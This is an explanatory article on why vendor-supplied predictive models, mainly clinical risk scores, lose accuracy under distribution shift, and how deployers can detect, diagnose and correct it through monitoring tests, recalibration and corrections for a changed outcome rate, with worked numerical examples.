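# Adapting and retraining a vendor-supplied AI model when its data change

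## Why does a purchased model get worse when the data change?

A predictive AI model uses what an organisation knows about a case to estimate something it does not yet know, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis or a borrower will default. Many organisations buy or rent such models. The US federal office for health information technology (ASTP, 2025) reported that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health record in 2024. Four in five of those hospitals had models from the company that supplied their record system. The vendor is the company that builds and supplies a model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

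Purchased models often lose accuracy even though nobody has altered them, either gradually over years of use or immediately at a new site. This is commonly called model drift. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* gives the example of a fraud detector built before the pandemic, when people shopped differently. The loss can be abrupt. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) mentions a hospital that shut down a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled during COVID-19.

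### A fixed model and its training data

A vendor trains a model on past cases with recorded inputs (a patient's age, blood pressure, laboratory results) and outcomes. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate a score from the inputs, so that its scores match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The weights usually stop changing once the model is deployed, so the same inputs then yield the same score in any hospital and any year.

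The model also learns patterns that hold only where its training data were collected. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for detecting hip fractures, built from 17,587 radiographs. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 on images held back from training. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. Most of the model's apparent skill came from which patients had been scanned on which machines, so a hospital with different scanners could expect little benefit from it.

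*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have. The new rate of pneumonia may not be 5%, however, because a model trained when the disease was rare may well underestimate the chance of pneumonia in doubtful cases. The usual guarantees of accuracy no longer apply in January, because they assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases.

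### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome, 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each set of inputs occurs, and P(y|x) is the risk of the outcome for a patient with those inputs. P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(x|y) is how often each set of inputs occurs among patients with a given outcome. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between training and use. The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

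The vocabulary goes back at least to Quiñonero-Candela's *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues tried to standardise it in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), but terms still vary. González, Moreo and Sebastiani list seven other names for label shift alone in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023).

One product can illustrate all three kinds. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a cardiac deterioration score trained on records from a general academic hospital in Boston and intended for a specialist heart centre.

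Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. The heart centre receives different referrals, so more of its patients have high levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, but each level carries the same risk as in Boston. A model can stay accurate if it has learned P(y|x) well across the whole range. Often it has not, because the training data included few patients at the levels that are now common. According to the paper, predicted risk at the heart centre is expected to rise with no matching rise in deterioration. If that happened, a given level would carry less risk than before, and the shift would no longer be purely covariate.

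Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. In the Boston data, deterioration occurred in about 4.4% of five-minute windows. The heart centre's rate is unknown, and the developers plan to estimate it from the first 500 patient-days of use. Label shift will have occurred if that rate is higher but patients who deteriorate show the same signs as in Boston.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and is more fundamental than a change in how common the outcome is. If doctors at the heart centre intervene earlier, patients with identical readings deteriorate less often, and the score is too high for them. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden economic change or a new loan policy as the common example. A model can also cause concept drift by working well. Van Calster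 and colleagues point out that when a risk score prompts effective treatment, some of the predicted events never happen, so the predictions look wrong.

The line between label shift and concept drift needs some care, because label shift changes P(y|x) too. Lipton and colleagues use coughing as their example. In normal times a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia. In an epidemic it is much stronger evidence, although pneumonia makes people cough exactly as often as before. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Write π for the outcome rate in training and π′ for the rate in use. Under label shift the odds of the outcome, for any patient, become

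new odds = old odds × r, where r = [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

The factor r is the same for every patient, but the change under concept drift can differ from patient to patient, and then no single number can correct it.

The direction of causation can help suggest which kind of shift to expect. Diseases cause symptoms, so a diagnostic model infers a cause from its effects, and label shift is a natural assumption. A borrower's debts and income help cause a default, so a loan model predicts an effect from its causes, which suits covariate shift better. These are still assumptions, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) holds that data without new outcomes cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Real changes also tend to involve more than one kind of shift.

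### Ranking and calibration

A model's discrimination and calibration can both get worse, but they do not always change together. Discrimination is how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly picked patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly picked patient without it, with ties counting half. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of patients with a score of 80% have the outcome. Calibration always refers to a particular population. González and colleagues note that a model cannot, in general, be well calibrated for two populations if label shift has occurred between them.

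*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) mentions a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate (hospital A) being used at a hospital with a 20% rate (hospital B). To use invented numbers, suppose hospital A has 100 patients with sepsis and 900 without, and the model gives only two scores, 5% and 30%, which are perfectly calibrated there. Hospital B has the same 900 patients without sepsis but 225 with it. Septic patients look the same at both hospitals, so this is pure label shift.

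| Score | A: patients | A: septic | A: observed rate | B: patients | B: septic | B: observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 850 | 90 | 10.6% |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 275 | 135 | 49.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,125 | 225 | 20% |

The AUROC is 0.72 at both hospitals because the same share of septic patients (60%) gets the higher score. But the predicted probabilities are much too low at hospital B, where the scores add up to 125 expected cases of sepsis and 225 occur. Multiplying the odds for each score by the factor r, which is 2.25, gives exactly the observed rates in the last column.

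The error matters because people act on the scores. Suppose both hospitals want a nurse to check every patient whose risk is 10% or more, so they set the operating threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert, to 10%. At A, the low-scoring group rightly goes unchecked. At B, that group's true risk is 10.6%, but its score is still 5%, so its 90 septic patients trigger no alert. Real sites can differ more than this. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, reports an incidence of 2.4% in its Suzhou patients and 9.7% in its Fuzhou patients, and attributes the model's miscalibration to that difference.

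Long-term records of unchanged models often show the same pattern. One example, recounted by Van Calster and colleagues, is EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Patients had become older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which would raise the scores. Care had also improved, which probably reduced deaths, so covariate shift and concept drift both seem to have contributed to the gap.

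A model's ranking of patients can improve while its calibration gets worse. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 2016 and 2017 emergency visits at a hospital in Western Australia, then ran it unchanged on data from 2018 to 2023. AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875. The average gap between predicted and observed probabilities also rose, from 0.012 to 0.047, and the forecast of beds needed per day, which had been almost exact, was off by 7.4 beds on average. The starting figures come from the data used to build the model, so they make it look better than it was, but the error in the bed forecast still matters because the hospital would use that forecast for planning.

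To find out how a model's calibration has failed, statisticians fit the new outcomes to its predicted log-odds and read off an intercept and a slope. A slope near 1 with an intercept away from 0 means that everyone's odds are off by the same factor, as at hospital B. A slope away from 1 means that the spread of the predictions is wrong, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, call the first case "level drift" and the second "structural drift". They found level drift across 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units, mostly in southern Poland. A model fitted to earlier years kept its ability to rank patients by risk but predicted too many deaths in the latest period.

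Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found declining performance in four systems at one large healthcare organisation, none of which had been retrained or reset. In a system that predicts transfer to intensive care, the calibration slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78, so a hospital monitoring only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. In an imaging system, AUROC fell further, from 0.86 to 0.79, while the calibration slope fell only to 0.89. Calibration usually worsens before ranking does, but deployers cannot assume that it will.

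Not every shift in the data does harm. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the hospital-software vendor Dedalus, followed six models for three conditions at two German hospitals. AUROC stayed steady from year to year. Calibration changed for sepsis and delirium but not for acute kidney injury, and these calibration changes made no measurable difference to the models' clinical usefulness at the relevant thresholds.

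### What the vendor holds and what the deployer holds

A team that has built its own model can compare the old data with the new and retrain it. When the model is purchased, the vendor has the weights and the training data, while the deployer has the new inputs and, after a wait, the outcomes. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the wait ranged from about a day for transfers to intensive care to as long as eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Even calculating the factor r in the sepsis example requires data from both organisations, since π comes from the vendor's records and π′ from the deployer's.

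How much a deployer can repair therefore depends on how much access the vendor gives. The finest distinctions between levels of access come from research on auditing AI systems, where outside auditors face the same barrier. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) separates black-box access (sending inputs and seeing outputs) from white-box access (weights included), with grey-box access between them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) classes the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) as grey-box access. For a deployer who wants to repair a model, five levels are useful.

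| Level of access | What the deployer can reach | Repairs it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | The model's outputs | Recalibration (adjusting the scores after they leave the model); a new threshold applied outside the product |
| Adjustable settings | Thresholds, alert rules and input mappings inside the product; instructions and reference documents for a language model | New settings; corrected inputs; revised instructions |
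| Hosted fine-tuning | A training service on the vendor's machines | Fine-tuning in the forms the vendor offers |
| Weights | A copy of the model | Any form of fine-tuning; test-time adaptation (changing the model in use, from inputs without outcomes) |
| Weights with training data | The copy and the cases behind it | Retraining from the start on old and new cases together; reweighting the old cases |

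Each level normally includes the repairs above it in the table, though a contract can forbid repairs that are technically possible. Some "scores only" products return just a verdict, such as alert or no alert, which leaves no probability to recalibrate. Commercial interfaces often return probabilities but withhold the raw scores behind them. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) attributes this to fear of theft, since raw scores make a model easier to copy.

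The most powerful generative models run on their vendors' own machines, according to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), so their customers can do hosted fine-tuning at most. Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, put a deployer at the fourth level but seldom the fifth, because developers rarely release the training data too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes an intermediate arrangement in which outsiders can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights.

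The same paper treats documentation and training data as a separate kind of access, which a vendor can grant whether or not it shares the weights. Deployers have reason to ask for it even when they receive only the model's scores. If hospital B's vendor disclosed only that 10% of the patients in its training data had sepsis, the hospital could calculate the factor of 2.25 from that figure and its own rate of 20%.

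## How can a deployer tell what went wrong?

Some organisations run software that retrains a model automatically when its performance drops. Brower-Sinning objects in *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models* that this refits the old model to new data without using any information about why it was doing badly. If a laboratory has changed its units, for example, converting them back fixes the problem, and retraining wastes money.

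It makes sense to check the data feeds first, then test whether the inputs have shifted, then find out whether the shift has made the model less accurate, and only then look for a cause. Checking the feeds takes little effort and requires nothing from the vendor, and an unnoticed fault in them can make the results of every later step unreliable.

### Broken feeds and changed coding

A fault in the software that collects and prepares the inputs can look exactly like a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. Recorded activity also falls if the software can no longer match users to their listening records and fills in zeros, but those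 users are listening as much as before and are no more likely to leave.

The researchers measured what happens when someone mistakes failed record matching for a real fall in listening. They estimated the model's F1 score on new data (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) using importance weighting, which gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. The estimate was off by only 0.01 on average when they simulated a real fall in listening, but by 0.16 when they simulated failed matching for half of the records. Assuming that performance had not changed would have given an error of 0.09.

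Common faults include missing fields, failed matches between tables, summaries that stop refreshing, and updates that change a unit or a code. Most leave traces in logs. A deployer can measure the share of missing values (before the software fills them in), the share of unmatched records and the age of each summary, and compare these figures with those from a period when the model worked well. To detect a changed unit or code, it can check whether the same source record still produces the same input. The coding of outcomes also needs checking, because a new definition of the outcome changes the measured accuracy even if the predictions are as good as before.

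The size of a fault is a poor guide to the damage it does. Leest and colleagues put five faults into twelve weeks of the streaming data. In week 6, many user profiles failed to match, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting a changed payment code would have helped most. In week 12, refreshing an out-of-date activity summary would have lowered the F1 score. The researchers knew which faults they had introduced, so a deployer looking for an unknown fault has a harder task.

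### Have the inputs shifted?

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test is a common way to compare a single input, such as age, in old and new data. It calculates the share of cases at or below each age in each dataset, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. A gap too large to be plausibly due to chance counts as a shift. Other tests compare all inputs together, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. Deployers without the vendor's training data usually have to use their own earlier records as the old data, which cannot reveal a mismatch with the training data that has existed since the first day of use.

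An alarm from such a test is weak evidence of harm. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new cases, the K-S test at the usual 5% level raises an alarm at a gap of about 6 percentage points. With 100,000 of each, it raises one at 0.6 points, a gap that would hardly affect most models. A hospital that tests 40 inputs separately can expect about two false alarms when nothing has changed, and more if it repeats the tests. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate. When they repeated the test as new data arrived, the rate soon rose above 10%.

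Even a large, genuine shift in the data can be harmless. *Efficiently Mitigating the Impact of Data Drift on Machine Learning Pipelines* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its hypothetical training data include many people with a bachelor's degree and a private employer, but few with a doctorate. If the new data come from a city with even more of these private-sector graduates, the model remains accurate and doesn't need retraining, because it has learned from plenty of such people. If the new city instead has many more people with doctorates, the model's accuracy can fall, because it had few such examples to learn from.

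To distinguish these situations, Dong and colleagues look for the kinds of case that a model gets wrong. They run it on cases with known outcomes, mark each prediction as right or wrong, and train a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs) to predict the marks. The tree divides the cases into groups, and the model is less accurate than average on some of them. In the real version of the income data, the model was 40% accurate on one group, defined by marital status and a working week of more than 84 hours, compared with 87.8% overall. They count a shift as harmful if such weak groups make up a clearly larger share of the new cases. Accuracy was 88.6% in a batch where their share had fallen and 79.3% in one where it had risen.

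They also tested their method on separating harmful from harmless shift in 100 batches of images from a mechanical simulation, half of which had harmful shift. It classified 98% of the batches correctly. The K-S test classified about 50% correctly, the same score it would get by raising an alarm on every batch. Three more elaborate shift tests also did well but took about a hundred times as long. The first method suits deployers because it needs only the model's predictions and some known outcomes, but it addresses only covariate shift. If the risk changes within a group but the group's share does not, the method does not detect the change.

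### Does the shift do harm?

A deployer that has outcomes can follow the model's errors directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for this that raises an alarm when

L(t) > U + ε

Here U is an upper bound on the model's error rate in the old data, L(t) is a lower bound on its average error rate over the first t new cases, and ε is the increase that the deployer will tolerate, say 5 percentage points. Both bounds allow for chance, and the lower bound holds for all t at once, so staff can check the result every day and the overall probability of a false alarm stays below a preset limit. The test works for any kind of shift, and it can track calibration error instead of wrong predictions.

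It can be hard to judge by eye which changes in the data will harm a model. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, the only distortion that consistently did serious damage was moving the digit to one side, which hardly affects a person's ability to read it. The test averages over the whole period, so a long good record delays the alarm after a sudden failure. Restarting the count at regular intervals shortens the delay but causes occasional false alarms.

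Newer versions need fewer true outcomes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model fill in the missing outcomes and correct its bias with a few true ones:

estimated error = error on unlabelled cases according to the second model + (true error on labelled cases − error on those same cases according to the second model)

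The limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the second model is, but a poor one delays the alarm. In an image test with one true outcome for every 15 unlabelled cases, the real error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, a modest gain over the original method's alarm at about step 800. A third method, which used no true outcomes, raised no alarm during the test.

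### Estimating accuracy when outcomes are late or missing

Many outcomes arrive late. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a default months after granting the loan. Early outcomes can mislead, because a recent loan with a known outcome must have ended quickly. Staff may also change outcomes by acting on the model's alerts.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without outcomes is to use the model's own confidence. If the model is well calibrated, predicting "no sepsis" for patients with a score of 30% is right 70% of the time. Averaging these chances of being right over all patients gives an expected accuracy. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that this average often beat more complex estimates under simulated covariate shift, but the best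 estimate depended heavily on the case. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a confidence threshold instead. If a model is right on 90% of old cases, they set the threshold so that 90% of those cases exceed it, then estimate the new accuracy as the share of new cases above it. On a range of image and text benchmarks, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

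The same paper also proves that no such method can work for every kind of shift. The two hospitals in the earlier sepsis example show why. Every score below 50% counts as a prediction of "no sepsis". At hospital A, 800 patients score 5% and 200 score 30%, so the estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which is correct. At hospital B, 850 patients score 5% and 275 score 30%. If only the mix of patients has changed, each score still means the same risk, and the estimate is 88.9%. If the shift is pure label shift, the same scores imply that 20% of patients have sepsis, and the estimate is 80%. The true accuracy is 80%, but a deployer cannot know which assumption holds without observing outcomes. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) describes a method that allows the outcome rate and some inputs to change together, but the method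 must still assume that the rest stays stable.

Concept drift is a worse problem for the estimate. Suppose that hospital A's patients and scores stay the same but the risk at each score doubles, to 10% and 60%. True accuracy falls to 80%, while the estimate stays at 90%. Any estimate calculated only from the inputs and the model would also stay the same, because neither has changed. This is likely to matter in practice, since *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites research in which concept drift was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real examples. In the streaming simulation, Leest and colleagues' estimate missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled, and the actual outcomes took 37 days to arrive.

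More elaborate monitors have the same limitation. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, and raise an alarm when the share of cases it flags grows. The second model's estimates can be quite inaccurate, as long as they are usually higher for worse errors. But the guarantee against false alarms holds only if the second model does not wrongly flag a larger share of cases than it did in the old data, and nobody can check that without outcomes.

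*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that measures how often slightly different versions of a model disagree with it. On hospital data from 2018 onwards, a model trained on earlier patients lost little or no accuracy, and the monitor raised few alarms. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was tested on other age groups, its accuracy fell clearly and the monitor detected the drop. But with only 10 to 50 cases from a heart disease dataset, the monitor's results varied widely between runs. The monitor also requires a special final layer in the model, so a customer who receives only scores would need the vendor to build that layer in.

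A deployer should therefore get some true outcomes even if they are expensive, for instance by asking experts to review a random sample of cases. A sample of 400 measures an error rate of around 15% to within about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a serious failure but not a small one.

### Attributing the loss to a cause

Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of cases in group A and 20% in group B. Group B's share of cases then rises from 20% to 50%, and the deployer measures an overall error rate of 15.5%.

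| | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% | 8% |
| Expected from the new mix alone | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% | 12.5% |
| Observed | measured on new cases | 15.5% |

The error rate has risen by 7.5 points. The new mix accounts for 4.5 of them, leaving 3 unexplained. Before looking for other causes, the deployer should check whether those 3 points could be due to chance. With 400 new outcomes they easily could be, but with 2,000 the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

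The next step is to measure the new error rate in each group. If group A is still at 5%, group B must have risen to 26%, and something has changed for group B in particular. If the rates are 8% and 23%, the problem affects both groups, which might suggest a faulty feed that the earlier checks missed. In either case, the cause could also be concept drift or a change of mix within the groups, for example if the members of group B are now older.

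Oaxaca and Blinder separately used this kind of calculation to study pay gaps in 1973, and economists have used it since. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces its connection to machine learning. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the general form for models, which splits the change in error into two terms. The first is the change due to the new inputs, with the error rate for each kind of input held at its old value. The second is the change in those error rates, averaged over the new inputs. A domain expert then sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth finding, and the method searches for subgroups with a large loss.

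The split depends on the order of the calculation. If group B's error rate has risen to 26%, and the deployer calculates the effect of the change in mix using the new error rates instead of the old ones, the change in mix accounts for 0.3 × (26 − 5) = 6.3 points and other causes for only 1.2. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing the old and new error rates on a shared distribution of inputs that lies between the old and new ones. Its example is a model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, where the deployer, like many others, has enough outcomes to evaluate the model but too few to train a new one.

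Some methods try to identify the cause. *WATCH* (2025) runs two monitors in parallel. One tracks inputs and outcomes together and adapts to mild covariate shift, and the other tracks only the inputs. The likely cause is extreme covariate shift if both raise an alarm, and concept drift if only the first does. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides the loss in performance among several possible shifts, but the user has to supply a diagram of which variables cause which. If the diagram shows outcomes causing inputs when the reverse is true, the method cannot identify concept drift.

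### From diagnosis to repair

Published detectors seldom come with instructions for what to do after an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several detectors from 2024 and 2025 and finds that none links its output to an operational response. The table below lists possible repairs for each diagnosis, though some may require more access to the model than a deployer has.

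| Diagnosis | Typical evidence | Candidate repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken feed or changed coding | Missing, stale or recoded values in the logs | Repair the feed or the input mapping and leave the model alone |
| Harmless shift | Inputs have changed but errors are within tolerance | Do nothing, and keep measuring errors |
| Label shift | Ranking is stable, and the odds are off by the same factor for everyone | Recalibrate the scores or move the threshold |
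| Harmful covariate shift | A group with a high error rate has grown, and its error rate is unchanged | Have staff review that group's cases; fine-tune or retrain with more of them |
| Concept drift | Error rates have risen within groups | Retrain or fine-tune on recent cases; recalibrate if the ranking is still good |
| Cause unknown | Alarms on inputs, with few or no outcomes | Collect a random sample of outcomes before changing anything |
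| Harm with no timely repair | Errors are beyond tolerance and the available repairs are too slow or do not work | Stop using the model and return to the previous procedure |

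## What can be repaired without changing the model itself?

A deployer that receives only a model's scores can still correct them before anyone acts on them. It can also move the threshold for action, clean up the inputs, or pass some cases to staff. Most of these repairs need little data.

### Recalibrating the scores

The usual method is logistic recalibration, which Cox proposed in 1958. It replaces a score p with a corrected score p′:

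logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here logit(p) is the log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. The deployer finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to recent cases with known outcomes, using logit(p) as the only input.

An intercept-only update fixes b at 1 and fits a. This multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, e^a, which corrects a model that predicts too many or too few events overall. An intercept-and-slope update also fits b, which corrects the spread of the predictions, narrowing it if they are too extreme (b below 1) and widening it if they are not extreme enough (b above 1).

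*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists a model's coefficients before and after each kind of update. The model, Eurolung1, was built on European data to predict heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The researchers applied it to 1,085 patients in Beijing, 91 of whom had complications.

| | Original | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | All coefficients re-estimated |
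|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Open chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The intercept-only update multiplies everyone's odds by 0.52, so a score of 10% becomes 5.5% and a score of 30% becomes 18%. The intercept-and-slope update multiplies every coefficient by about 1.34 and changes the same two scores to 4.5% and 22%. A deployer could make either correction without seeing the model's coefficients.

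Re-estimating all the coefficients changes the model itself, and here it produced some doubtful results. The coefficient for open surgery changed sign based on 25 patients who had it, and the coefficient for kidney disease grew tenfold based on five patients with the disease. The gain in AUROC was tiny and probably overstated, because the new model was tested on the same patients used to estimate its coefficients.

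Recalibration cannot improve ranking. AUROC depends only on which patient in each pair has the higher score. As long as b is positive, the formula is increasing, so a patient who scored higher than another before the correction still does afterwards. The difference of 0.001 in the table is presumably due to rounding. However, if a deployer fits separate corrections for separate groups, such as two age bands, patients in one group can overtake patients in the other, although the order within each group stays the same.

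### How well recalibration works over time

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested five policies on US lung transplant data. They fitted a model that predicts death within a year to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009. Then, using 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, they updated the model on each quarter and tested it on the next. Mortality was 17.8% in the first period and 13.2% in the second. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

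| Policy, applied every quarter | Parameters re-estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Let statistical tests choose the update | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Re-estimate everything | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

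Re-estimating every parameter did worst because a quarter contained only about 60 deaths, or about four per parameter. When each update used eight quarters instead of one, it reached a Brier score of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.602, matching recalibration. The recalibration policies did about equally well with one quarter or eight.

The design gave every form of updating an advantage because it used each quarter's one-year outcomes to predict the next quarter, whereas a real transplant programme would have to wait a year for those outcomes.

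Recalibration also worked during the pandemic, when changes were much faster. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) built models that predict whether a patient in hospital with COVID-19 will survive 28 days. They used data from 34,912 patients of Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, and set aside the later 25,677 to simulate live use. Survival was 77% among the earlier patients and 89% among the later ones. Without updates, the main model's predicted probabilities differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.119.

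Every 500 patients, the self-updating version checked this gap on the latest 2,000 patients and recalibrated if it exceeded 0.03. This cut the overall gap to 0.016 and hardly changed AUROC (0.758 without updates, 0.755 with them). Changing only the intercept gave a gap of 0.021, and re-estimating all the coefficients gave a gap of 0.014 with a slightly lower AUROC of 0.749. Levy and colleagues chose recalibration because it needs fewer patients.

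A single recalibration does not last indefinitely. In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023) took a pneumonia model from Malawi to 20 Kenyan hospitals, where its predicted odds of death were too low by a factor of about 2.2. They recalibrated it on 30,343 children admitted up to 2018. Among 20,326 children admitted from 2019 to 2021, its predicted odds were too low by about 14%. Severe lack of oxygen had become nearly twice as common, and AUROC had fallen from 0.78 to 0.75. Most of the original error had gone, but the recalibrated model was still not perfectly calibrated, as Ogero and colleagues concluded.

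### Correcting for a new outcome rate

Recalibration needs recent outcomes, which may take months to arrive. Under pure label shift, a deployer can correct the model's predictions without them if it knows how common the outcome was in the training data and is now. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to derive the correction, which multiplies every patient's odds by the factor r from the sepsis example.

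Suppose a vendor built a model where 5% of patients had the disease, and the deployer's rate is 15%. For a patient with a score of 0.20:

old odds = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

r = (0.15 / 0.85) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) = 3.35

new odds = 0.25 × 3.35 = 0.84

corrected score = 0.84 / 1.84 = 0.46

This is an intercept-only update with a = ln(3.35) = 1.21, except that the deployer calculates a from two rates instead of fitting it to outcomes.

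Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a correction of this type on 30 medical image tasks. They trained each model on one mix of diseases and tested it on mixes up to ten times as unbalanced. In two-class tasks, correcting the scores cut the error rate by an average of 25%, and the method still worked when the estimates of the new disease rates were slightly wrong. Temperature scaling, a popular way to recalibrate neural networks, did not solve the problem because it divides all the log-odds by one number, which changes their spread but cannot shift them up or down.

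These results show what the correction can do when its assumption holds. The researchers created each new mix by resampling images from the same source, so the images typical of each disease could not change, as they might in a real hospital. The correction is also rare in practice, and Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 studies that had used the same image datasets mentioned recalibration.

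### Estimating the new rate without outcomes

The new rate can come from medical records or public health statistics. If neither is available, the deployer can estimate it from the model's own outputs. One way uses the model's known error rates, an idea that Lipton and colleagues trace back to epidemiology in the 1960s. Suppose the model flags a share T of the patients with the disease and a share F of those without it. If it now flags a share m of all patients, then

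m = T · π′ + F · (1 − π′), so π′ = (m − F) / (T − F)

In the sepsis example, a score of 30% counts as a flag. At hospital A the model flags 60 of the 100 septic patients and 140 of the 900 others, so T is 60% and F is 15.6%. At hospital B it flags 275 of 1,125 patients, or 24.4%. The formula gives (24.4 − 15.6) / (60 − 15.6) = 20%, which is the true rate.

This method uses only verdicts, so it works even if the scores are badly calibrated. It needs T and F, which must come from the vendor or from the deployer's own earlier cases, and it becomes unreliable if the model discriminates poorly. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that the calculation can amplify small errors. In the sepsis example, if m is wrong by 2 points, the estimate is wrong by 4.5 points. If T and F were only 10 points apart, the same error in m would make the estimate wrong by 20 points.

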